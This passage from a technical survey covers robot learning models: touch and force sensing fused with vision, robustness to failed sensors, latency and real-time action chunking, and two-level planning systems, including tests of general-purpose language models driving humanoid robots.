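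The CogACT2 team also compared its model with InternW0-Δ on a real two-armed robot, after training both on the same demonstrations. CogACT2 completed 80% of attempts to pour water from a kettle, and InternW0-Δ completed 60%. With unfamiliar objects and tablecloths, CogACT2 picked up an object and put it in the right place in 60% of trials, compared with 20% for InternW0-Δ. Predicting the future may still help a model of a given size, but none of the comparisons tests that directly by adding or removing prediction while keeping the rest of the model and its data the same.

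## How can an agent combine senses that differ in speed and content?

Most of the robot models described so far take in camera images, an instruction and joint readings. That is enough to reach for a mug, but much of what matters once the gripper closes doesn't appear in the image. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (Xiang, Wang and Yuan, 2027) lists what a robot can measure only at the point of contact: whether it is touching the object, how the force is distributed, whether the object is slipping, and the object's exact local shape. The camera may also lose sight of the object at the moment of contact (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, *Learning Physical Interaction*, 2026).

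### What a camera can't measure

An object slips when the force pulling it along the fingers exceeds the grip force times a friction coefficient. A 400-gram mug weighs about 3.9 newtons, so each of two fingers carries about half of that. With a coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 3.9 newtons. If the mug is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.25, each finger has to press with at least 7.8 newtons, although the mug looks almost the same in a photograph.

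Robots rarely know the coefficient of friction. According to Xiang and colleagues, researchers usually infer slip from vibration, tiny movements of the object or stretching of the sensor's surface. Parts of the contact area start to slip before the whole object moves, which can give the robot time to tighten its grip.

A wrist sensor measures force along three axes and torque around each of them, which gives six numbers. Fingertip arrays measure pressure at up to about 100 points. The most detailed touch sensors contain a small camera that films a soft gel from the inside. Their output is an image, so developers can process it with networks designed for images. All of these sensors measure how a material deforms, but because their materials and designs differ, a model trained on one touch sensor often works poorly with another.

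### Different clocks, missing sensors and little data

In RH20T, a large public collection of robot recordings, the cameras deliver about 10 images per second and the wrist sensor delivers 100 to 125 force readings, so at least ten readings arrive for every image. Averaging them would hide short events. If a peg hitting the edge of a hole causes one reading of 20 newtons among nine of zero, the average is only 2 newtons. Ignoring the extra readings is no better, because a dropped mug falls about 5 centimetres between two images but only half a millimetre between two force readings.

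The sensors' clocks also have to be synchronised. A hand moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 1 centimetre in 50 milliseconds, so if the force readings are late by that much, the model learns to associate contact with images that show the hand in the wrong place.

Some robots lack a sensor that others have. The RH20T dataset covers four kinds of robot arm, one of which has no physical force sensor. Because of this and gaps in the recordings, about 12% of the data has no force readings.

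Touch data is also scarce. RH20T has about 54 million frames, but the touch studies below used only 50 to 100 demonstrations per task. Collecting more on real robots is expensive, and simulators still reproduce friction and slip poorly. Within a recording, touch is informative only during brief periods of contact, while the camera is informative in almost every frame. Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *VT-WAM* that a network trained on both therefore learns to rely on the camera. The Perceiver had a similar problem with sound, and blanking out the video in some training examples reduced it.

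### Kepler-Encoder: three streams in one vector

Kepler-Encoder, which Singh and colleagues at Menlo Research presented in July 2026, compresses camera, joint and wrist data into a single vector. It works as follows:

1. A frozen vision transformer turns the camera image into 196 tokens, one for each patch.
2. The joints and gripper provide 8 tokens. A joint's token holds the sine and cosine of its angle, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are nearly the same position but very different numbers. It also holds the joint's speed, if the robot reports it.
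3. The wrist provides up to 13 tokens, one for each reading that arrives before the next image. Each holds six numbers for force and torque and nine for the hand's position and orientation.
4. Linear layers convert all 217 tokens to the same length, 256 numbers, and add a tag for the modality.
5. Eight learned queries gather information from the tokens by cross-attention, as in the Perceiver. After two rounds, the software averages the eight results into one vector of 256 numbers.

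Each attention operation computes 8 × 217 = 1,736 scores, compared with 47,089 for full self-attention among the tokens. The vision transformer stays fixed, so training changes only about 2 million weights.

Force readings are mostly small, with occasional large spikes at contact. The encoder compresses them with

symlog(x) = sign(x) · log(1 + |x|)

which turns a reading of 1 into 0.69 and a reading of 100 into 4.6. Small forces stay distinguishable, and a single collision doesn't dominate the training loss.

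Masks handle missing sensors. For a six-joint arm, the software fills the seventh joint's token with zeros and blocks the queries from using it. Each joint token also marks which of its values are real, because zero can be a genuine reading. The same network can therefore run on robots with different joints, or on one without a force sensor.

During training, the network has to predict each stream from the other two:

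L = Σₖ ‖hₖ(z₋ₖ) − targetₖ‖²

Here k is the hidden stream (camera, joints or wrist), z₋ₖ is the encoder's output without it, and hₖ is a small network that makes the prediction. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the target vector from the hidden stream, so the network doesn't have to reproduce every pixel. The encoder could reach a perfect score by giving every input the same vector, so extra loss terms keep the vectors spread out.

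### What Kepler-Encoder learned about force

Singh and colleagues tested whether training with force and joint data changed what the encoder extracts from images alone. They gave the trained encoder only the camera image and fitted a linear formula to predict the wrist sensor's force and torque readings from its output. The table shows R², the share of the variation in those readings that the formula explains. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

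| Robot arm | Raw image features | Encoder trained on images only | Encoder trained on all three streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexiv | −0.005 | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| UR5 | −0.115 | −0.019 | −0.001 |
| KUKA | 0.103 | 0.067 | 0.187 |

Raw image features explained at most about 10% of the variation in force. Training on all three streams improved the result for every robot, but on the UR5 it only brought the score up to zero. Most of what the encoder learned about force seems to come from the hand's position. When the researchers removed the part of the force that the hand's position and orientation could predict, R² was close to zero for all three robots. The encoder had probably learned that a hand in a certain place is usually pressing on something, a pattern that fails in the cases where a force sensor is most useful.

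For all wrist data together, including the hand's position, the encoder trained on all streams scored 0.282. An identical encoder trained only on images scored 0.142, and raw features compressed to the same length scored 0.234. For joint angles and the gripper, the encoder trained on all streams scored about the same as the compressed raw features (0.304 against 0.308), because the joints are usually visible in the images. Training with an extra sense therefore helped mainly where the images provided little information.

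One encoder shared across several robots also worked about as well on each robot as an encoder trained only for that robot. The single-robot encoders did much worse on other robots. The shared encoder didn't generalise well to new robots, though. When the researchers left one arm out of training, it was worse than raw image features at estimating that arm's joint state, except on the Franka arm, where both failed.

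When a sensor fails, the encoder keeps running, but the meaning of its output changes, and the masks can't fix this. With all sensors available, a linear formula recovered the wrist data from the encoder's output with an R² of 0.67. With only the camera, the same formula scored −0.53, while a new formula fitted to the camera-only output recovered some of the wrist data, with an R² of 0.28. An action network trained with every sensor present could therefore start producing bad movements when one fails.

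### Using disagreement between sensors to find faults

Because Kepler-Encoder predicts one stream from the others, a large prediction error can indicate that the sensors disagree. Singh and colleagues tested this on the UR5 arm without further training. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty example gets a higher error than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

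The score was 0.90 when the joint or wrist data was outside its normal range, and 0.69 when it came from a different scene. The first fault is easier to detect, since ordinary software can also check whether a value is out of range. Detecting the second requires comparing the data with the image, and in that test the normal example got the higher error nearly a third of the time. That is too unreliable for an emergency stop, but the signal could still be useful alongside other checks.

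The encoder also handles only one image at a time, with the wrist readings taken before the next one, so it can't follow how a grip develops over several images. The researchers expect this to limit what it can learn about force. They plan to give each token a time code built from waves with periods from milliseconds to seconds. Cross-attention could then combine readings at their original rates, but the team hasn't tested this yet.

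### Adding touch to a trained robot model

Kepler-Encoder doesn't control a robot, so its results can't show whether touch improves control. Other teams have added touch to vision-language-action models that were trained without it. Some put touch tokens into the same sequence as images and words. Others gave touch its own expert network, used touch to correct planned movements, or trained the model to predict future contact.

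*Tactile Modality Fusion for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Morissette, Abyaneh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most controlled comparison. All the models it compares started from OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to OpenVLA, and learned from 80 demonstrations per task. The tasks were pushing round pegs into holes, plugging in a USB cable and opening a drawer, using a real arm with a gel sensor on its gripper. The researchers then tested the models on square and pentagonal pegs and an HDMI cable, none of which were in the training data.

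| How touch enters | Success, trained tasks | Success, new tasks | Average peak force, trained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No touch | 58.1% | 54.7% | 14.9 N |
| Tokens in the shared sequence | 64.8% | 73.3% | 10.3 N |
| New cross-attention layers | 48.0% | 49.3% | 13.4 N |
| Adjusting the image features | 86.7% | 86.7% | 8.7 N |

The best version, TacFiLM, adds no tokens. It averages the features of the touch image into one vector, from which a small network computes two numbers, γ and β, for each image feature F. The vision network then continues with

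F · (1 + γ) + β

If F is 2.0, γ is 0.5 and β is −0.2, the new value is 2.8. γ and β both start at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before touch was added.

The version with cross-attention did worse than the one without touch. It adds six attention layers between the image and touch features, and Morissette and colleagues suspect that 80 demonstrations were too few to train them. Adding a sense can evidently make a working model worse if the connection disturbs it.

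Touch also helped in ways that success rates don't measure. For a square peg with 3 millimetres of clearance, the model succeeded in 93.3% of trials both without touch and with touch tokens, but the tokens reduced the average peak force from 18.3 to 9.3 newtons. Robots that handle fragile objects could therefore benefit from touch even when it doesn't help them complete more tasks.

### Does a robot need to be pretrained on touch?

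In *SimpleTouch*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave touch its own expert and asked whether the model also needed large-scale training in controlling robots by touch. They started from π0.5, which already had an action expert. A frozen encoder called T3 turns each touch image into 197 tokens, which the new touch expert processes separately from the backbone. The action expert then uses information from both the backbone and the touch expert. During training, the touch expert also predicts touch readings at ten future points in time, but the model skips this step when controlling the robot.

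The researchers compared this model with others on six simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations and 100 trials for each. The table shows the results for two of the tasks and the average for all six.

| Model | How touch enters | Lifting a can | Inserting a tube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | no touch | 59% | 34% | 46.3% |
| Tactile-VLA | tokens in the backbone | 15% | 56% | 41.8% |
| FTP-π0.5 | separate expert | 26% | 72% | 45.2% |
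| FTP-1 | separate expert, pretrained on touch control | 65% | 79% | 66.7% |
| SimpleTouch | separate expert | 68% | 100% | 77.5% |

FTP-π0.5 and FTP-1 have the same architecture, and comparing them shows that pretraining on touch control can help a lot. But SimpleTouch did better than both without that pretraining, so a robot doesn't need it on these tasks if the rest of the model uses touch well.

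SimpleTouch still depends on T3's earlier training on a large collection of touch data. When Yang and colleagues replaced T3 with a network trained on ordinary images, success on the four tasks that don't involve lifting fell from 74.3% to 67.8%. Touch training therefore helped, but ordinary image features worked surprisingly well, probably because a gel sensor produces images.

The amount of detail in the touch input mattered more. On the same four tasks, success was 39.0% without touch, 57.5% with one summary token per sensor and 74.3% with all 197 tokens. Removing the prediction of future touch lowered success from 74.3% to 68.8%, and training T3 along with the rest of the model lowered it to 70.5%. TacFiLM did well with a single averaged vector, but it used different tasks and a different base model.

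The table also shows that all the touch models were better than π0.5 at inserting a tube, but Tactile-VLA and FTP-π0.5 were much worse at lifting a can, which depends mostly on vision. With only 50 demonstrations, adding touch may have made the model worse at what it already did well.

Some of the scores need caution because details of the setup or training can apparently matter as much as an added sense. Without touch, SimpleTouch inserted the tube in 64% of trials, while π0.5, which also relied on vision, managed 34%. On a real robot, SimpleTouch completed 57 of 80 trials, FTP-1 50 and π0.5 30. Both touch models convincingly outperformed π0.5, but the difference between them is small. Each plugged in a USB connector in only 30% of trials.

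### Predicting what the robot will feel

Tian and colleagues' VT-WAM extends the world-action model Fast-WAM with separate experts for vision, touch and action. In training, it learns to generate future camera images, future deformations of the fingertip sensors and the robot's movements, all by flow matching. When it controls the robot, it doesn't generate future images but still predicts future touch together with the movement.

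Tests on a real robot arm covered six tasks: wiping a board, wiping a vase, peeling a cucumber, inserting a plug, inserting a tube and swiping a card. With 100 demonstrations and 20 trials per task, VT-WAM succeeded in 71.7% of trials, and Fast-WAM without touch succeeded in 45.0%. OmniVTLA, which takes in touch but doesn't predict it, reached 35.8%, hardly more than the 32.5% of π0.5 without touch. OmniVTLA was better than π0.5 at inserting the plug and the tube and slightly better at wiping the board, but worse at the other three tasks.

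The team also tested different rules for which tokens can use information from which others:

| Version | Wiping a vase | Inserting a tube |
|---|---|---|
| No touch | 55% | 25% |
| Full attention | 65% | 40% |
| Restricted attention, first touch frame only | 40% | 30% |
| Restricted attention, whole touch sequence | 70% | 50% |
| The same, with attention guidance | 85% | 55% |

With restricted attention, image tokens cannot attend to touch or movement tokens. Touch tokens attend to the current image, and movement tokens attend to both the current image and the touch sequence. This did slightly better than full attention, but the difference was only one or two successes in 20 trials per task. A clearer advantage is that the robot no longer has to generate future images while it works.

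Attention guidance addresses the model's tendency to rely on the camera. During contact, training adds a penalty of

max(0, p_v − p_t)

where p_v and p_t are the shares of attention that a movement token gives to vision and touch. A split of 70% to 30% adds 0.4, and an even split adds nothing. In one trial, the researchers lowered the vase while the robot was wiping it. The view from the wrist camera barely changed, and without guidance the model kept attending mainly to the image and didn't respond. With guidance, it shifted its attention to touch and restored contact.

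The two studies' results conflict on whether a robot should use predicted touch to choose its movements. In SimpleTouch, movements based only on current readings succeeded in 74.3% of trials. Success fell to 70.3% when the model generated touch and movement together, and to 67.3% when it predicted touch first. In VT-WAM, by contrast, movements that could use only the first touch frame were much less successful, and on the vase they did worse than movements without touch.

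One possible explanation is that SimpleTouch gets more from the current reading, because it has a strong pretrained encoder and keeps all its tokens. The tasks also differ, since wiping requires steady pressure over a long movement. Neither study tested the other's design, so the question remains open.

### Correcting a movement after planning it

Touch can also correct a movement that another network has already planned. The planner can then stay slow and general while a small, fast component handles contact. Shan and colleagues describe several robot systems built this way.

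In a comparison by Tian and colleagues, one of them, RDP, succeeded in 34.2% of trials, while a simpler model of the same general type, which used touch only as an input, succeeded in 21.7%. Nearly all the gain came from wiping and peeling, where RDP succeeded in 48.3% of trials and the simpler model in 25.0%. On the other three tasks, RDP succeeded in 20.0% and the simpler model in 18.3%. Small corrections are probably enough to keep pressure steady, but they can't correct a plan that moves a plug to the wrong place.

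*FORTH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar correction for grip. Its controller detects the start of slip and tightens the grip by a limited amount. On a thin shell that dents permanently, its peak grip force was 29 times lower than that of a simple reflex, which kept increasing the force and crushed the shell. This shows the value of a limited correction, but is little evidence of how the controller compares with a model that has learned to use touch throughout.

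### Full mixing or restricted attention?

Most of these results favour keeping touch partly separate. Adjusting the image features worked better than placing touch tokens in the shared sequence, a well-designed touch expert worked better than tokens in the backbone, and restricted attention was at least as good as full attention. The exception is the cross-attention version that Morissette and colleagues tested, which kept touch separate but did worse than a model without touch.

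The number of connections is therefore only part of the explanation. The successful designs also preserved what the model had learned about images and gave it touch features from a pretrained encoder. Full mixing might do better with far more touch data, but none of these studies had enough to test that.

### Sound

None of these touch models takes sound as input, although contact often produces it. According to Shan and colleagues, vibrations travel through objects and tools, so a sensor can detect contact some distance away. A microphone could also detect contact through the air, for example by picking up the click of a plug that the gripper hides from the camera.

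Adding the soundtrack greatly improved the Perceiver's classification of video clips, but the labels in that test mostly named sounds. A robot would also have to separate useful sounds from the noise of its own motors.

### Does fusion survive a damaged sensor?

One argument for giving an agent several senses is that one can take over when another fails. Morissette and colleagues tested this by freezing half of the camera frames while the robot inserted a round peg. Without touch, success fell from 86.7% to 73.3%, while TacFiLM, which uses touch, still succeeded in all 15 trials. Dimming the image by 80% didn't reduce success even without touch, so that test was probably too easy.

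*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case, cars. In a driving simulator, it introduces faults in the camera, the lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) or both, including a blank picture, mud on the lens and a blocked section of the laser scan. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that falls with each traffic violation, so completing 80% of a route with a factor of 0.5 gives 40.

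| Model | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors, equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| Both sensors, cross-attention | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Both sensors, weighted by reliability | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

When the two sensors were weighted equally, adding an undamaged lidar to a damaged camera didn't help. The average score fell slightly, but scores varied by about 6 points between runs, so the drop may be chance. Cross-attention helped a lot, although its weights depend on the content of the features and don't directly measure whether a sensor is working.

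The best model, VG-SAF, estimates the unreliability, V, of each part of the camera image and laser scan. It learned to do this from artificial faults, where the damaged parts were known exactly. The model multiplies each feature by exp(−ηV), where η is a learned number. With η = 1, a feature with V = 0.1 keeps 90% of its strength and one with V = 3 keeps 5%. A muddy corner of the image can lose its influence while the rest remains useful. A second weight adjusts how much the model relies on the camera as a whole relative to the laser scanner.

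Those reliability estimates can also be wrong. When both sensors were damaged, VG-SAF shifted attention from the lidar to the camera, even as the camera image got worse. This is probably because its unreliability estimates rise much more steeply for the lidar than for the camera.

The test is also limited because its faults came from the same catalogue as the training faults, though with new random settings and sometimes greater severity. Tao and colleagues don't report scores with both sensors intact in this comparison, so it is unclear how much normal driving ability survived. They also didn't test the healthy sensor alone, which would show whether fusion is better than switching off the damaged one. The networks that process each sensor's data are convolutional, so the results are evidence about fusion in general, not specifically about transformers that put everything in one sequence.

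Two studies that tested perception but not driving found similar limits. In *CRUISE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model helps identify unreliable regions, but under sensor faults this improved results by only 1.6% to 4.3% relative to the best competing method of estimating uncertainty. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five ways of combining camera and radar and found that fusion didn't by itself make a system robust. Moderate damage to the camera images caused severe errors because the systems relied mainly on the camera and limited the influence of doubtful radar readings.

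## Can one model plan and move in real time?

A robot and its surroundings keep moving while its model computes. π0's robots take up to 50 commands per second, or one every 20 milliseconds. At that rate, 100 commands are due in the two seconds a reasoning model might spend writing out a plan. Even a VLA model that writes no text usually needs more than 20 milliseconds to get from a camera image to a movement. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) points out that a slow chatbot only annoys its user, while a slow robot could spill hot coffee in someone's lap.

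### Where the time goes

Fan and colleagues timed NEO-VLA, their encoder-free model with a flow-matching action expert, on a single RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card from 2020. Each request returns actions for 30 future moments.

| Stage | Ten flow-matching steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Turning images into tokens | 3.1 ms | 2.7 ms |
| Backbone | 84.8 ms | 84.7 ms |
| Action expert | 163.4 ms | 32.4 ms |
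| Total from request to chunk, on the robot | 261.9 ms | 153.5 ms |
| Total from request to executable plan | 286.2 ms | 178.5 ms |

As in π0, the action expert reuses the backbone's stored keys and values. Without this cache, each chunk would need ten passes through the backbone, which would take 848 milliseconds and bring the total to more than a second. Each step of the expert takes about 16 milliseconds. The last 24 milliseconds go to inverse kinematics, the calculation that turns a desired hand position into joint angles.

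Cutting the steps from ten to two saves 108 milliseconds. It also changes the movements, and Fan and colleagues used ten steps in all their success tests on the real robot, so the two-step version may be less accurate. With two steps, the backbone accounts for the largest share of the delay, and even an action expert that took no time would leave about 146 milliseconds.

Improving the software saved more time than reducing the number of steps. Fan and colleagues compiled the model into code tailored to the chip and stored some inputs that don't change within a request. This cut computing time from 515 to 283 milliseconds and shifted the predicted positions by at most 0.002 centimetres.

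### Moving while the model computes

NEO-VLA takes 286 milliseconds to produce a plan, so it can produce about 3.5 plans per second. Action chunks, which are short sequences of commands, fill the time between plans. If the robot carries out 50 commands per second, a chunk of 30 lasts 600 milliseconds. The arm can stop after each chunk and wait for the next, or the software can compute the next chunk while the arm is still moving.

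| | Ten steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in motion, if the arm waits | 68% | 77% |
| Longest reaction time, if the arm waits | 1,172 ms | 957 ms |
| Longest reaction time, if the software replans constantly during movement | 572 ms | 357 ms |

The reaction times assume that the event happens just after the camera takes a picture. With ten steps and an arm that waits for each chunk to be computed, the robot needs 286 milliseconds to compute the current chunk, 600 to carry it out and another 286 to compute a chunk from the next picture. A mug that slides off a shelf one metre high lands after about 450 milliseconds. Only the two-step version that replans during movement would always begin to respond before the mug lands, and even then it might not catch it.

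Computing during movement also makes it hard to join one chunk to the next. With ten steps, the arm carries out 14 more commands before the new chunk arrives, so the first 14 entries in that chunk are out of date. The rest may not fit what the arm is doing. If the old chunk was taking the arm over an obstacle and the new one goes under it, a sudden switch makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two chunks may send it into the obstacle.

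Black and colleagues address this with real-time chunking, which treats the new chunk like a picture with a missing part:

1. While the arm carries out one chunk, the software takes a new observation. It estimates from recent delays how many commands, d, will pass before the next chunk is ready.
2. It fixes the first d entries of the new chunk to the commands that the arm will carry out anyway.
3. The model fills in the rest by flow matching. An added correction pulls the entries that overlap with the old chunk towards their old values, and the pull weakens further into the future.
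4. The software switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

For a chunk of H entries, of which the robot carries out s before switching, the weight of the pull on overlapping entry i is

W = c·(eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1), with c = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1)

With H = 50, s = 25 and d = 6, entries 0 to 5 have a weight of 1 because the robot is committed to them. The weight falls to 0.88 for entry 6 and 0.19 for entry 15. The last 25 entries have a weight of 0, so the model can choose them freely.

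The team tested this with π0.5 on six real tasks for two arms, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in network cables and folding shirts. They also ran the tasks with added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds. Real-time chunking worked as fast and as well with the added delays as without them. The version that stopped between chunks got slower as the delay grew, and two versions that averaged overlapping chunks shook the arms so badly that they triggered the robot's safety stop.

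Real-time chunking hides the delay but doesn't remove it. With 200 milliseconds of added delay, the robot was committed to about 16 commands, or 320 milliseconds of movement, that no new image could change. This did little harm because cables and shirts mostly stay where they are. Black and colleagues mention legged walking as a more dynamic case, but they tested it only in simulation.

### When the delay grows

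Delay can hurt performance even when nothing in the scene moves by itself. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compares several remedies on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, using SmolVLA as the base model, which has about 0.6 billion weights. The table gives approximate success rates without delay and with observations 20 commands old, or 400 milliseconds at 50 commands per second.

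| Method | No delay | 20 commands late |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to each chunk when it is ready | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training the model to continue from fixed commands | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| Giving the model the arm's future position | 57–61% | 49–56% |
| Correcting each command with a small network | 70% | 58% |

The arm's own motion probably caused the collapse in the first row. LIBERO's commands specify how fast the hand should move, not where it should end up, so a chunk planned from an old hand position leads to the wrong place. Giving the model the arm's future position addresses this directly, but in this test the positions came from recorded demonstrations. A real robot would have to predict them, so the scores from this test are an upper limit.

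Real-time chunking did far worse in this test than on Black and colleagues' real robots. SmolVLA is a much weaker model than π0.5, and here the robot carried out all 50 commands of each chunk, which left few chances to correct a mistake. The real robots could also retry most tasks until time ran out.

The correction network, called A2C2, was the most reliable remedy at long delays. For every command, it receives the latest image, the planned movement and features from the large model, and computes a small adjustment. This takes 7 milliseconds on an RTX 3090, compared with 405 for a full chunk, so it fits easily between two commands. (NEO-VLA produces a chunk in 262 milliseconds on the same type of card although it has more than three times as many weights. Size alone clearly doesn't determine speed.)

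### A reasoning model above a faster one

A correction network can adjust a grasp, but it can't infer that the coffee mugs are probably in the other cupboard. Many systems use a large vision-language model for that kind of reasoning. It interprets the request, breaks it into steps and periodically checks progress, while a faster VLA model turns each step into movement. PaLM-E already worked roughly this way in 2023.

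Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics family follows this pattern. Version 1.5, from September 2025, paired a reasoning model called ER, for "embodied reasoning", with a VLA model. ER took in images and requests, planned the steps in words and could use tools such as web search. The VLA model turned those steps and camera images into motor commands. Google DeepMind also introduced a training method called motion transfer, which let one kind of robot use skills that the model had learned from recordings of another.

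The next version added a smaller model that runs on the robot itself. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes the three parts:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | people's requests and views of the scene | plans, replies to people and tasks for the VLA model |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | images and instructions | movements of a whole humanoid or a two-armed robot |
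| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | images and instructions | movements, computed without a network connection |

ER 2 can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. It detects when a step has begun or ended, which is necessary for repeating a failed step. It can also coordinate several robots. The VLA model controls a humanoid's legs as well as its arms, whereas earlier versions controlled only the upper body. It can also tie knots using a five-fingered hand with 22 separately controlled movements.

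The on-device model builds on motion transfer. According to Parada, developers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has very different joints and sensors. That is few for a new body, since the touch studies used 50 to 100 demonstrations for a single task. But the announcement includes no success rates for the adapted robots, and no delays or control rates for any of the three models, though it acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster.

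*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new VLA model on 10 November. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, and a Chinese press report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), lists some of the results. The success rate rose from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Depending on the type of task, the success rate rose by 30% to 100% relative to an earlier model, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

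### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Google DeepMind also tested the two-level system on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), another Chinese report, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed and put each in the right container. ER tracked the overall job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

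Google DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and didn't disclose how many attempts there were, how long each took or how fast the line moved. Without the number of attempts, it's hard to tell how precise the 96% is. If 24 of 25 attempts succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%. It also matters what counted as one attempt. If it was a single bracket, a set of ten would be complete and correct only about two times in three, assuming errors are independent.

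The missing figure for pace matters at least as much. Even an accurate robot is useless if it takes two minutes over a set of parts and the line needs a set every minute. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of additional training greatly improved performance, and that performance fell only slightly on the real line. This suggests that the skills carried over from practice to the factory, but Cardenas has an obvious interest in the result.

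### Splitting the work without instructions in words

The levels of a two-speed system can communicate through proposed movements instead of language. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes Real-Time EXPO-FT, in which the slow level is a VLA model. It starts computing before the current chunk of movements runs out and proposes several chunks to follow it. When the robot needs the next movement, a small network edits the proposals using the latest observation. Another network estimates how well each would turn out, and the software picks the one with the highest estimate.

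In the Gemini system, the slow model plans what the robot should do next and the VLA model generates the movements. In Real-Time EXPO-FT, both levels control movement, and the fast one updates it. This should help if a mug has shifted by a centimetre. If someone has taken the mug away, all the proposed movements may be equally useless, and the robot has to wait for the slow model. The two arrangements solve different problems, so one robot could use both.

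*RAVEL* (2026) describes a less rigid division. Its action network keeps refining queued movements while the vision-language part updates at its own rate. The action network takes into account how old the latest visual information is.

### A general-purpose model drives a humanoid

Recent tests suggest that a robot may not need a dedicated VLA model. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well general-purpose models could control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

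The researchers connected each model to the body through a coding-agent harness, software that lets a language model write programs, run them and use the results. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice episodes in different scenes. It then started afresh in ten new scenes, keeping only copies of the notes, code and skills it had written to files. This let it learn from practice without changing its weights.

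This arrangement also eases the timing problem, because a program can send commands many times a second, while a language model would be far too slow to write each one. When a model writes a routine for pressing a piano key and reuses it, the routine handles part of what a VLA model does in the Gemini system. The test is therefore good evidence that a robot can work without a separately trained VLA model, but weaker evidence that it can work without a fast layer.

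The results fit this interpretation. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, which all involve rigid objects and fairly predictable movements. Plates and laundry were much harder. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

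In earlier experiments, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what models can do, found that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves. They could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller instead.

The humanoid test leaves out real-world friction and slip, and its scores are based on the final state of the scene, not speed. Tests on real robots give lower success rates but show rapid progress. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports a test by the robotics company XDOF in which two-armed robots attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model to unfold a T-shirt in this test, after 143 failed attempts by others.

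General-purpose models also took first and second place in November's Robot Intelligence Index, ahead of every dedicated robot model, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On five benchmarks the company has tracked since January 2025, the best system now succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. But Playground says robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

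新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, another Chinese report, describes how four general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, performed in a simulated test called RoboColiseum. They did better than dedicated robot models at following instructions and judging space, but all four lost to a dedicated model called Paimon at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. Planning was slow in one set of trials, where a task took an average of 32.5 minutes and 16.7 planning decisions, or about two minutes per decision. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, it took 58 minutes.

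A two-minute delay is harmless when nothing in the scene changes before the robot acts. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had GPT-6 Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. The fifth attempt was very good, and working slowly does not harm a painting. The same delay would be a problem if the robot were carrying a full cup through a room with people in it.

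### Conversation as a real-time task

Models that listen, watch and speak continuously face the same problem, even when they don't control a robot. A person can interrupt at any moment, so a model that doesn't process new sound until it has finished its answer is like a robot that must finish a chunk of actions before it can react.

Moshi, a speech model from 2024, avoids this by processing the user's voice and its own as parallel streams, in slices of 80 milliseconds. Taking in new sound requires one slice, and Moshi's own voice lags by another, so the total delay is at least 160 milliseconds. Its developers reported about 200 milliseconds in practice, less than NEO-VLA needs for one plan. Moshi doesn't take in video, which would add many more tokens to each slice.

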